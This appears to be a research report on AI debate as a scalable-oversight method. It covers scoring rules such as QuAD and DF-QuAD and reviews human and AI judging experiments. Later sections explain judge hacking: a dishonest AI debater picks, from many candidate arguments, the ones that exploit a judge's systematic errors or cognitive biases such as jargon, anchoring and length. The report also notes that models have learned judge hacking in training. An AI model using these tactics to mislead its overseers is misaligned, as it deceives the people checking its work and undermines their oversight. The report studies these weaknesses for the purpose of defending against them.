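Few people could say whether they were 95% or 99% sure that a contract clause applies, but in a 20-step argument, that difference in confidence at each step determines whether the whole argument is probably sound or probably unsound. To be 90% sure of the whole argument, a judge would need to be about 99.5% sure of each step.

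The last two columns show what can happen when the steps depend on one another. Suppose all 20 steps rely on the same set of measurements, which has a 95% chance of being sound, and nothing else can go wrong. Then the steps are all right or all wrong, so the whole argument has a 95% chance of being right. In an obfuscated argument with one false step, each of the 20 steps also has a 95% chance of being right, but the argument certainly fails. The separate steps have the same scores in both cases, so any formula that uses only those scores gives both arguments the same result.

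One solution is to ask judges how likely each step is to be right *if all the earlier ones are right*. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that every step is right, even when the steps depend on one another. In the example with one false step, a judge who has accepted the first 19 should give the last one a probability of zero. But the judge has to keep the earlier steps in mind, which makes it harder to divide the work among people who each see only one step.

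The product also differs from the probability that the conclusion is true, because the firm may be entitled to leave its contract in March even if the system's argument for this is wrong. If an argument has a 36% chance of being sound, and its conclusion would still have a 50% chance of being true if the argument were unsound, the conclusion has a 68% chance of being true overall.

Another option is to give the whole argument the score of its weakest step. The probability that every step is correct can't be higher than this score, and equals it only when the other steps add no further doubt. This method also ignores the added risk of a longer argument, so an argument with 20 steps at 95% each gets the same score as an argument with one such step.

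Judges' mistakes have the opposite effect. If judges wrongly reject 5% of sound steps and their mistakes are independent, a sound argument with 20 steps has a 64% chance of having at least one step rejected. The organiser might then conclude that long arguments are bad, when they only give judges more chances to be wrong.

### Weighing support against attack

Products and minimums work for arguments in which every step is necessary. Many arguments instead have considerations on both sides, some of which bear on others. Computational argumentation, a branch of AI research, represents such an argument as a graph in which each consideration supports or attacks another. A rule then determines how strong each consideration is.

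Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, describe a widely used rule called QuAD, short for Quantitative Argumentation Debate. Every claim starts with a base score between 0 and 1. QuAD works upwards from claims that nothing supports or attacks, which keep their base scores. For any other claim, it calculates one or both of these values:

- With attackers: base score × the product of (1 − strength) for all the attackers.
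- With supporters: 1 − (1 − base score) × the product of (1 − strength) for all the supporters.

If a claim has both attackers and supporters, its final strength is the average of the two values.

Suppose the claim that the firm can leave in March has a base score of 0.5. One argument supports it with strength 0.8, and another attacks it with strength 0.6. The attack alone would lower the score to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2, and the support alone would raise it to 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. The claim's final strength is the average of these two values, 0.55.

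With averaging, a debater could strengthen a claim under attack just by adding nonsense in its favour. Without any supporter, the claim would have a strength of 0.2. If the debater adds a worthless supporter with a strength of 0, the value with supporters is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and averaging this with 0.2 raises the final strength to 0.35.

A later version, DF-QuAD (for "discontinuity-free"), avoids this. It combines the supporters into one strength and the attackers into another, then moves the base score according to the difference. In the original example, support exceeds attack by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the claim moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.6. Adding a worthless supporter to the claim that has only the attacker leaves its score at 0.2. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD in its main experiments. DF-QuAD always returns the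 same result for the same graph and base scores, so anyone can check the calculation.

*Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) points out another weakness in both versions. Once one attacker has a strength of 1, further attackers make no difference, and the same is true of supporters. Under DF-QuAD, one supporter and one attacker at full strength cancel out, even if there are a hundred other strong supporters.

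Repeating a point can also raise a claim's score. Under either version, one supporter with a strength of 0.5 raises an unopposed claim from 0.5 to 0.75. If the debater rewords the same point and the organiser enters it as a second supporter, the claim rises to 0.875. Someone therefore has to merge duplicates before calculating the scores.

These rules are also a poor fit for arguments that need every step. If 19 steps have a strength of 0.95 and the twentieth has a strength of 0, QuAD gives the conclusion a strength of almost 1, even though the argument has failed. The organiser should combine necessary steps separately and use QuAD only to weigh the other considerations.

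The base scores also matter a great deal. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so their results depend only on which arguments support or attack which. In one debate, about whether random breath tests deter drunk driving, the main claim had one attacking argument with a strength of 0.75 and three supporting arguments with strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The claim's final score was 0.49, and it would have been the same if all the supporting evidence had been invented.

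The researchers also tested whether four AI models would rank arguments in the same order as QuAD when given only the text of a debate. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.11 with simple instructions. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 0.46 for short online debates and 0.35 for scenes from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models agreed less with QuAD on longer debates, and one of them generally agreed less when the researchers rearranged the arguments without changing the graph. These results are a reason not to substitute a model's ranking for the QuAD calculation. However, the models' rankings may have reflected differences in the quality of the arguments, which QuAD can't account for when all base scores are equal, so the disagreement doesn't show that the models judged badly.

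### People scoring one step at a time

All of these methods need good scores for the individual steps. In its experiment with film reviews, Ought asked participants to give each step a probability between 0% and 100%. Some saw the main claim and judged how likely it was to be true, assuming all the smaller claims beneath it were true. Others saw one smaller claim and judged it from a few quotations. At least four people scored each step.

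Ought used the weakest-step rule, but also had to combine several people's scores for each step into one. In the setting that gave the 69% accuracy reported earlier, the researchers used practically the lowest score and required it to be above 23%. With about 32 judgments per tree, one sceptical participant was usually enough to get a claim rejected.

Acceptance was fairly trustworthy under this rule, since 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true, but 14 of the 24 true claims were rejected. With the same judges and arguments, the researchers also tried taking the score a quarter of the way up from the lowest and requiring it to be at least 50%. They then accepted half of the true claims, but only 60% of the accepted claims were true.

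The scoring rule had to be harsh because participants tended to believe what they read. Most steps had an average score above 50%, even when the claim was false. People also disagreed widely about the same step. Nine of the 25 false claims had a very weak step (below 25%, again using the 25th-percentile score), compared with one of the 24 true claims.

Breaking the arguments down further made little difference. The best settings produced the right verdict on 33 of 51 claims (65%) when the main claim rested directly on quotations, and on 34 of 49 (69%) when there was a layer of smaller claims in between. The researchers don't consider this a demonstrated improvement.

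One problem was that a step can look convincing on its own but fail in context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit in a short quotation. True claims could also be hard to support with a quotation, because a review might make it clear that a film is good by describing scene after scene, without any single sentence that shows it.

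Mistakes by the people who built the trees also contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections of true claims under one setting. The same expert, an Ought employee, wrote both the claim and the tree, and chose claims that suited small trees. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, so they weren't always working from a single step. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the method would work on arguments written by somebody else about a harder subject.

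Anyone repeating the experiment should use one set of argument trees to choose the rule for combining scores and another to measure its accuracy. If a small change in the cut-off changes many of the verdicts, the organiser shouldn't rely on them. Ought also suggests starting with simpler arguments, such as ones about arithmetic, to find out whether people disagree because the steps are difficult or because they don't understand the task.

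### Keeping only the confident verdicts

If judges report their confidence, the organiser can act on the verdicts they are sure of and set the rest aside. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) describes an early version, in which judges could decline to answer if they weren't sure enough.

In their 2026 study of debates about little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues tried several confidence cut-offs on the verdicts of human judges who had read a debate. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but left only 27.6% of the verdicts.

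Confidence was a useful signal, since verdicts below the highest cut-off were right only about 56% of the time. But a quarter of the verdicts that passed it, with a confidence of 85 or more, were wrong, so the organiser shouldn't read a confidence of 85 as an 85% chance of being right. Judging by the percentages, probably only about 60 verdicts passed the highest cut-off, so their true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower.

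A cut-off that works for one procedure may not work for another. In the same study, consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. An organiser who applied a cut-off from debates to consultancy would probably accept more verdicts, with no reason to think they were any better. The organiser can check for this by comparing accuracy above and below the cut-off for each procedure, using questions with known answers.

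Somebody also has to decide what happens to the other 72.4% of the questions. They might go to a second judge, a longer debate or an expert, or remain unanswered. If the organiser drops them, the reported accuracy will cover only the questions on which judges felt sure, which may well be the easier ones. The questions for which people most need help from AI systems could be mostly among those dropped.

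## Testing judges on questions with known answers

Experimenters test judges on questions with known answers to learn how the judges would do on questions nobody can check. How useful the results are for this depends on what the experimenters hid from the judges and what they compared the debates with.

### How to build a test

Suppose a firm wants AI systems to help its managers interpret supply contracts. It takes several hundred contracts that its lawyers have already analysed and writes a question about each, with one right answer and one plausible wrong one. Two AI debaters read the contract and argue for opposing answers, and a manager who hasn't read it picks the winner.

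A test can inform us about supervising a more capable system only if the judge lacks something the debaters have. In some tests, the judge can't see the text being debated, which creates an information gap. Experimenters have also given judges too little time to read the text, asked about subjects the judges know little about, or used a weaker AI model as the judge. Researchers call such tests "sandwiching" because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-expert judge and that of the expert who supplies the right answer. In an early test by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant or the people on their own.

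The firm also needs comparison groups for direct judging and for consultancy, with a consultant who is wrong half the time. Another group can read the whole contract to show how well a fully informed manager would do.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%, the firm would need about 360 verdicts in each group. The verdicts would also have to be independent, and ten from one manager provide less information than one from each of ten managers. Most of the experiments with human judges are smaller.

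### Choices that create or hide an effect

When the managers can't see the contract, direct judging is little better than guessing, so almost any information from the contract will help. If the debaters quote the contract and accuracy rises, the quotations alone may explain the whole improvement. The firm can test this by showing another group the same quotations without the arguments. If the managers can search the contract themselves, direct judging becomes a much harder baseline for debate to beat.

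Judges can be more accurate on average with a consultant that is usually right than with a debate, even if debate is much better at exposing wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it believed. On questions about a hidden text, it chose the right answer 88% of the time. Judges who heard this consultant were right more often than judges who heard a debate in which one side chose its answer the same way. But they believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas judges in debates caught far more of the wrong choices.

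Bad questions lower every judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 mistakes that their strongest judge made on a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from AI models. In six cases, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a convenient reading. Questions that are too easy are also a problem, because judges who already know the answers have no room to improve.

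The choice of judges also affects the results. Several of the experiments below kept only the better half or two-thirds of the people they recruited. This is reasonable if an organiser will select judges the same way, but the results shouldn't be read as describing people in general.

### Hurried readers with the whole story

The first two studies let judges see the full text but gave them little time. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY, a collection that Guan and Hou later used to train debaters. Fourteen experienced writers each argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and chose one to three supporting quotations.

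The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They saw either the story alone, the story with quotations for both answers, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments as well. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. The quotations helped the workers find the right part of the story, but the arguments gave no further help.

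One possible reason is that the writers didn't respond to each other, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the false argument. Another is that some workers distrusted the arguments. Of the 91 who answered a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after being misled.

The same group tested rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten professional writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16 and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when they also saw the arguments, and 72.2% when they saw the rebuttals as well. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The arguments still made no difference when the researchers increased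 the penalty for wrong answers, so that judges declined to answer unless they were fairly sure.

Both studies compared debate with giving the judge a searchable story and the best quotations from both sides, rather than with no help at all. That is the right comparison for deciding whether arguments are worth reading once the judge has the evidence, and in these two studies they were not.

### Judges who never see the story

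In the next experiments, judges could no longer read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. The software highlighted these passages so that the judge knew they were genuine.

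With human debaters, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The study had no separate group for direct judging, but judges stated a probability before each debate began. In 91% of debates it was between 45% and 55%, so without help they would have been close to guessing.

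Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, which is no meaningful difference. This was mainly because GPT-4 was an unconvincing consultant when it argued for the wrong answer. Human consultants in that position fooled the judge 40% of the time, but with GPT-4, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). GPT-4 was also a dull debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared. A test with weak debaters can therefore understate both the risk of consultancy and the benefit of debate.

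Accuracy also made the sessions with GPT-4 look better than their scores did. Judges of debates between copies of GPT-4 were right almost four times out of five, but their average score was −1.20, compared with −0.89 for debates between people. Under the study's scoring rule, described earlier, a judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges of the AI debates would have scored better on average by doing that, because the rule penalizes extra rounds and confident mistakes.

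The comparison between human debate and consultancy has weaknesses. The researchers started collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed in between. The same people judged many sessions, so the sessions weren't fully independent. Partial checks for these problems supported the result, but it was already close to the threshold for statistical significance.

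Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported stronger evidence a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They again hid the story from the judges and let debaters show verified quotations, but used more convincing AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 candidate arguments, and the researchers used another prompt to select the most persuasive. AI judges were right 48% of the time with direct judging, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate. For human judges, the figures were 60%, 78% and 88%.

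The human figures for debate and consultancy come from a test phase with 953 verdicts. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who best agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, to avoid selecting people who happened to get the right answers. Each judge received 47 questions. Readers with unlimited access to the stories had scored 89% on a slightly harder selection of questions, so debate brought the judges close to those readers' level. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

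In tests with AI judges, the researchers also varied how persuasive the AI systems were. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The debate result is encouraging because an organiser can measure persuasiveness without knowing the right answers.

Khan and colleagues say that their debaters' only advantage was information. They also warn that the method depends on verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell. Kenton and colleagues point out that quotations alone helped Khan's judges more than quotations with arguments, which fits what Parrish and colleagues had found with hurried readers. The two debaters may have helped mostly by searching a long story for the passages that mattered, each with a reason to find what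 the other left out. This is useful, but it is a narrower kind of help than making a difficult argument understandable.

### Judges who see everything the debaters see

A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still reason less well than the system. Kenton and colleagues tried to imitate this by having weak AI models judge a stronger one. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate them. The four judges were all AI models, not humans, and ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

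In three of the collections, which involved an article the judge couldn't see, debate beat direct judging for every judge except Gemma. But every judge did better still when it read the article, so it makes sense to give the judge the source, where possible, before trying debate.

Five collections of questions covered mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge, and the judges had the same information as the debaters. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, and the result for Gemini 1.0 Pro was inconclusive. Gemma did worse with debate than alone, probably because it couldn't use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. On the ninth collection, which combined text with images, debate made no clear difference.

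Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's reasoning but the judge failed to act on it, so a better critic would not have helped.

Longer debates and worked examples made little difference to the AI judge's accuracy, and asking the judge to reason step by step before answering tended to reduce it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train models mostly to answer questions directly, which leaves them with little training in judging debates. People have plenty of practice at listening to two sides of a dispute and might do better, but results from AI judges can't show whether they would.

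### Judges who already hold an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have views, whereas almost nobody has a view about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges considered 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

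Each judge gave a verdict before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The AI systems could cite reference sources. The 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions had the following results.

| Judges' beliefs | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
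| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

According to the paper's summary, debate improved accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures are relative to consultancy. Both groups were about 7 points more accurate after debate than in their own earlier verdicts. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

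The groups differed mainly in how they reacted to a consultant who was wrong. The published counts imply that mainstream judges who heard such a consultant gave the right verdict 29% of the time, compared with 47% for sceptics. When the consultant was right, the figures were 86% and 82%. Mainstream judges may have been more willing to trust a consultant who cited scientific sources. Even this difference is uncertain, because a direct test of whether the advantage of debate depended on the judge's beliefs was inconclusive.

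The comparison depends on the consultant being wrong half the time. In the same counts, 84% of verdicts across all judges were right when the consultant was correct, and 37% when the consultant was incorrect. If those rates held, a consultant who was right in more than about 70% of sessions would lead to higher average accuracy than debate did. But judges would still accept most of the consultant's errors, and a real system's errors would probably fall on harder questions, where judges are even less likely to notice them.

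Rahman and colleagues also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges, so the study doesn't show how human sceptics respond to debates about climate. On the COVID-19 claims, they also had GPT-4o judge using personas that matched the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters knew about the persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for human judges. It is unclear why a persona would help.

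### Ten unfamiliar technologies

In all of these experiments with human judges, the debaters had a text that the judge could not freely read. Carro and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no such text. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, arguing from what the model had learned in training, and the judges were people without expertise in the subject. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, three of which involved judges working alone.

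The ten developments under debate included supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each development, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific claims, each with one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction.

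Each judge first said which of two general statements about the technology was true, such as that someone had, or had not, achieved controlled nuclear fusion. The researchers used these answers to group judges by whether they started with a true or false general belief, and aimed for groups of roughly equal size. The judge then chose between two specific statements, gave a confidence from 0 to 100, read three rounds of debate with up to 100 words per turn, and chose again. In consultancy, the judge exchanged messages with a single AI system instead.

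The researchers started with about 690 people, told them not to look anything up, and excluded those who finished too quickly or failed a simple question about what they had read. Each person judged only once, so one person's habits couldn't affect several results.

| Procedure and general belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
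| Debate, false belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy, false belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The rise after debate was statistically significant, even after correction for multiple comparisons, but the small fall after consultancy was not.

Consultancy was at least as persuasive as debate. It changed the minds of 34 out of 80 judges, but 18 of them moved to the wrong answer and 16 to the right one, as one might expect when half the consultants are lying. Debate changed the minds of 23 out of 92 judges, and 19 of them moved to the right answer. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

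In a third experiment, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same technology. For example, learning that supersonic airliners once carried passengers might help someone answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the statements before the debate and 58.4% on the new ones afterwards. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for people who were asked about the same statement they had read about. But the result could also be due to chance, and the data are compatible with a difference of 13 to 15 points between the two groups in either direction.

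### What a rise from below chance shows

The percentages for debate correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before reading and 53 afterwards, which matches the group size that Carro and colleagues report. With so few judges, the true accuracy after debate is uncertain. A 95% interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing between the two statements.

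The significant result therefore shows only that judges were right more often after the debate than before it. An organiser would probably want to know whether judges did better than chance after the debate, which this result doesn't establish.

These judges started below 50%, so their accuracy could have risen without their learning anything. They had believed the false statement more often than not, which is easy to do when its author meant it to be plausible. If the debate had confused them all into guessing at random, accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%.

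Of the 54 judges who started with a wrong answer, 19 switched (35%), compared with only 4 of the 38 who started with a right one (11%). Judges who were only guessing would have abandoned right and wrong answers at the same rate. A gap this large is unlikely to be luck, so the debates seem to have moved judges towards the right answers.

In the same study, another 232 people read a debate and gave their own verdict before joining a panel. Combined with the original 92, that makes 324 people, of whom 157 (48.5%) were right before reading and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The interval for the final figure is about 53% to 64%, which excludes 50%. Pooling the groups after seeing the results calls for some caution, but both did the same task up to their individual verdicts. The best estimate from this study is therefore that reading a debate raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points rather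 than 16, and leaves judges slightly more accurate than chance.

The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the interval runs from 6 points lower to 24 points higher. Judges improved by 19 points more with debate, with an interval of about 2 to 36 points, which excludes zero before any correction for multiple comparisons. But part of that difference may exist because the judges who read debates started lower and had more room to improve.

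An accuracy of 58.6% would be poor for a working system, but the judges had spent a few minutes on an unfamiliar subject, with no quotations they could trust and no sources to consult. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them, so a few of the verdicts marked wrong might be defensible.

### AI judges and the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows six of them, with no instructions about what to believe.

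| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Two other small open models also declined, but not significantly.

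The training data for most of these judges probably included the relevant facts. A judge that is already right 93% of the time can't gain 16 points, and debate could worsen more of its answers than it could improve. The researchers therefore also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each technology, which lowered their average accuracy before debate to around 50%. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. Both gains were significant.

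Claude Sonnet 4 held more firmly to its assigned belief after debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, though neither change was clearly more than chance. Its instructions may explain this. They told it to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that stubbornly kept its assigned view would still be following the first of these instructions.

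The same debates helped one AI model judge and badly misled another, so a result for one model is a poor guide when choosing a different one as a judge. The paper's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate, which is true of some of these models in some conditions. None of these results can replace a test with people.

### Where debate has helped and what remains untested

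Judges improved most when debaters could show them evidence that they didn't already have and had good reason to trust. Judges who couldn't read a story improved a great deal when both sides could show them genuine quotations from it, but those who already had the story and the quotations gained nothing from the arguments. An organiser whose judges can't read all the source material should therefore make quotations checkable first.

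Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on the debaters' skill. The advantage was clear when skilled people or carefully selected AI arguments supported the wrong answer, but it disappeared when GPT-4 lied so badly that judges could tell without hearing from an opponent. Current systems are likely to lie more convincingly, so the older comparisons with GPT-4 are a bad guide to the risk of relying on a single adviser.

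Where judges and debaters had the same material, AI judges gained little, and mostly when they were weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Human judges gained modestly in the study of unfamiliar technologies, but this is a single study. Strong prior opinions didn't prevent a gain in the COVID-19 experiment. In all of these experiments, the debaters argued in good faith for whichever side they were given, and no experiment trained them to look for arguments that exploit a particular judge's weaknesses.

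All of these tests with human judges used questions that a fact or a short passage could settle. The judge read at most a few pages, then chose between two answers, one of which was certain to be right. Nobody appears to have measured human accuracy on debates about a long proof, a large program or a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. The physics debates at OpenAI did not produce such figures either. Elasky and colleagues tested debates about programs and logic puzzles, but with AI judges.

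Judging real research is even further from anything that has been tested. A judge of the social science study described at the start of this report would have to decide whether dozens of choices were reasonable, and there may be no single fact that settles the matter. An organiser could mix old studies whose main results later proved wrong with studies that held up, and ask judges who don't know the outcomes to decide which is which after a debate. The AI debaters could remember the outcomes, since they are supposed to know more than the judge. The judges would need to be people, because an AI judge that remembered the outcomes would make the test worthless.

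## Errors that judges share and arguers can exploit

The tests described so far mainly measure how well judges handle ordinary arguments. Judges may do far worse on arguments that a debater has selected because they persuade judges. How much worse depends on whether judges' errors are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

A judge might not repeat a random error, such as misreading a date, but will repeat a systematic error whenever the same kind of argument or question comes up. For example, a judge who mistakes legal jargon for expertise will do so on any contract, and other judges probably will too. AISI lists several causes of systematic error, including prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots.

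Random errors average out across judges. If five judges each have a 20% chance of accepting any false argument, and they err independently, a majority accepts it only about 6% of the time. A dishonest debater also can't learn anything from such errors, because a false argument that won once is no more likely than any other to win again.

Systematic errors don't average out across judges. Five judges with the same bias will all accept the same false argument, and the debater can reuse it. AI judges make systematic errors too. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of them share most of their mistakes.

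### From 80% to almost zero

Suppose a judge correctly rejects 80% of false arguments, and the errors are systematic, so the judge accepts the same 20% every time. A debater who writes a single false argument without knowing the judge's weaknesses wins 20% of the time.

Suppose the debater writes ten arguments and can tell which ones would mislead the judge. The judge is right only if none of them would, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The table shows how often the judge is right as the debater chooses from more arguments.

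| Arguments to choose from | Judge who rejects 80% of false arguments | Judge who rejects 95% | Judge who rejects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 37% |

If the errors were random, the figures in each column would stay the same all the way down.

The calculation favors the liar because it assumes that the liar can predict the judge's reactions perfectly and that the ten arguments are independent, when ten versions of one idea might all fail together. It also leaves out the opponent. If the opponent could expose half of the arguments that would otherwise fool the judge, the judge would be right 35% of the time against the best of ten, instead of 11%.

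The honest side can choose its best arguments too. Khan and colleagues let both sides use the most persuasive of 16 candidates, and their judges did well. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, choosing the best of ten arguments raised accuracy by 20–40%, but it also let debaters exploit the judge in some cases.

Selection does the most damage when only the false side can use the judge's error. Both debaters can exploit a judge's preference for long arguments, but only a debater defending the mistake can exploit a judge's belief that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones.

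### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues have seen models learn to do it in training. In Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, June 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so judges have to be right about any claim that a hostile debater could lead them to, not just right on average.

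Recursive debate shows why this is so demanding. Suppose that all 15,625 claims at the bottom of the earlier tree are true and the judge is right about 95% of them. The judge would wrongly reject about 780. A dishonest Bob chooses the branch at every level, so he can win by leading the debate to any one of those 780 claims. If Alice is the liar, she writes the claims herself, so she can try to make the false step a claim the judge already believes.

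*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, describes the same problem by distinguishing the questions people normally face from the questions that trained debaters steer them towards. People could be almost always right about the first kind and usually wrong about the second. The organiser can find the second kind by reading the debates, so it makes sense to measure judges' accuracy on those questions, and to repeat the measurement whenever the debaters have had more training.

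Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that diverse juries could help, though they expect a larger jury to make no difference if its members share a bias.

### Four styles of argument in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much an argument's style can sway human judges. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a high-school quarterback disappears the day before an away game because his mother, who thinks football is dangerous, has locked him in a room at home.

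One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. The judge hadn't read the story. Each debater described the events, made its accusation and then rebutted the other's case. The debaters could interpret the facts differently but couldn't invent any.

The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles:

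- Anchoring gives an early piece of information so much weight that later evidence counts for less.
- Fallacies are flawed reasoning that sounds valid, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones.
- Jargon is technical or legalistic language that adds no evidence.
- Length makes an argument seem more thorough.

They gave each style to the side that was right in some debates and to the side that was wrong in others, with two versions of each. Including one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates. They recruited 400 people to judge one debate each, with a small bonus for naming the culprit, and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. Of the 369 who remained, 297 read a manipulated debate and 72 read an unaltered one.

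On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If 50% of judges would otherwise have blamed a suspect, about 59% would when the accuser used one of these styles.

| Style | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
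| Length | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect. Only about 74 people judged each one, which is too few to detect shifts of this size reliably. The styles also showed no sign of differing in strength, so the table doesn't help decide which to ban. The longer arguments included an extra supporting reason, so even a clear effect of length might have been partly due to content.

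The study used only four stories, and the interval accounts for chance differences between participants but not for the possibility that other stories would give different results. The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if the style moved at least one of six AI models towards the side using it and moved none away; otherwise they generated it again. The study therefore can't show how often jargon or a fallacy would sway people in an ordinary debate.

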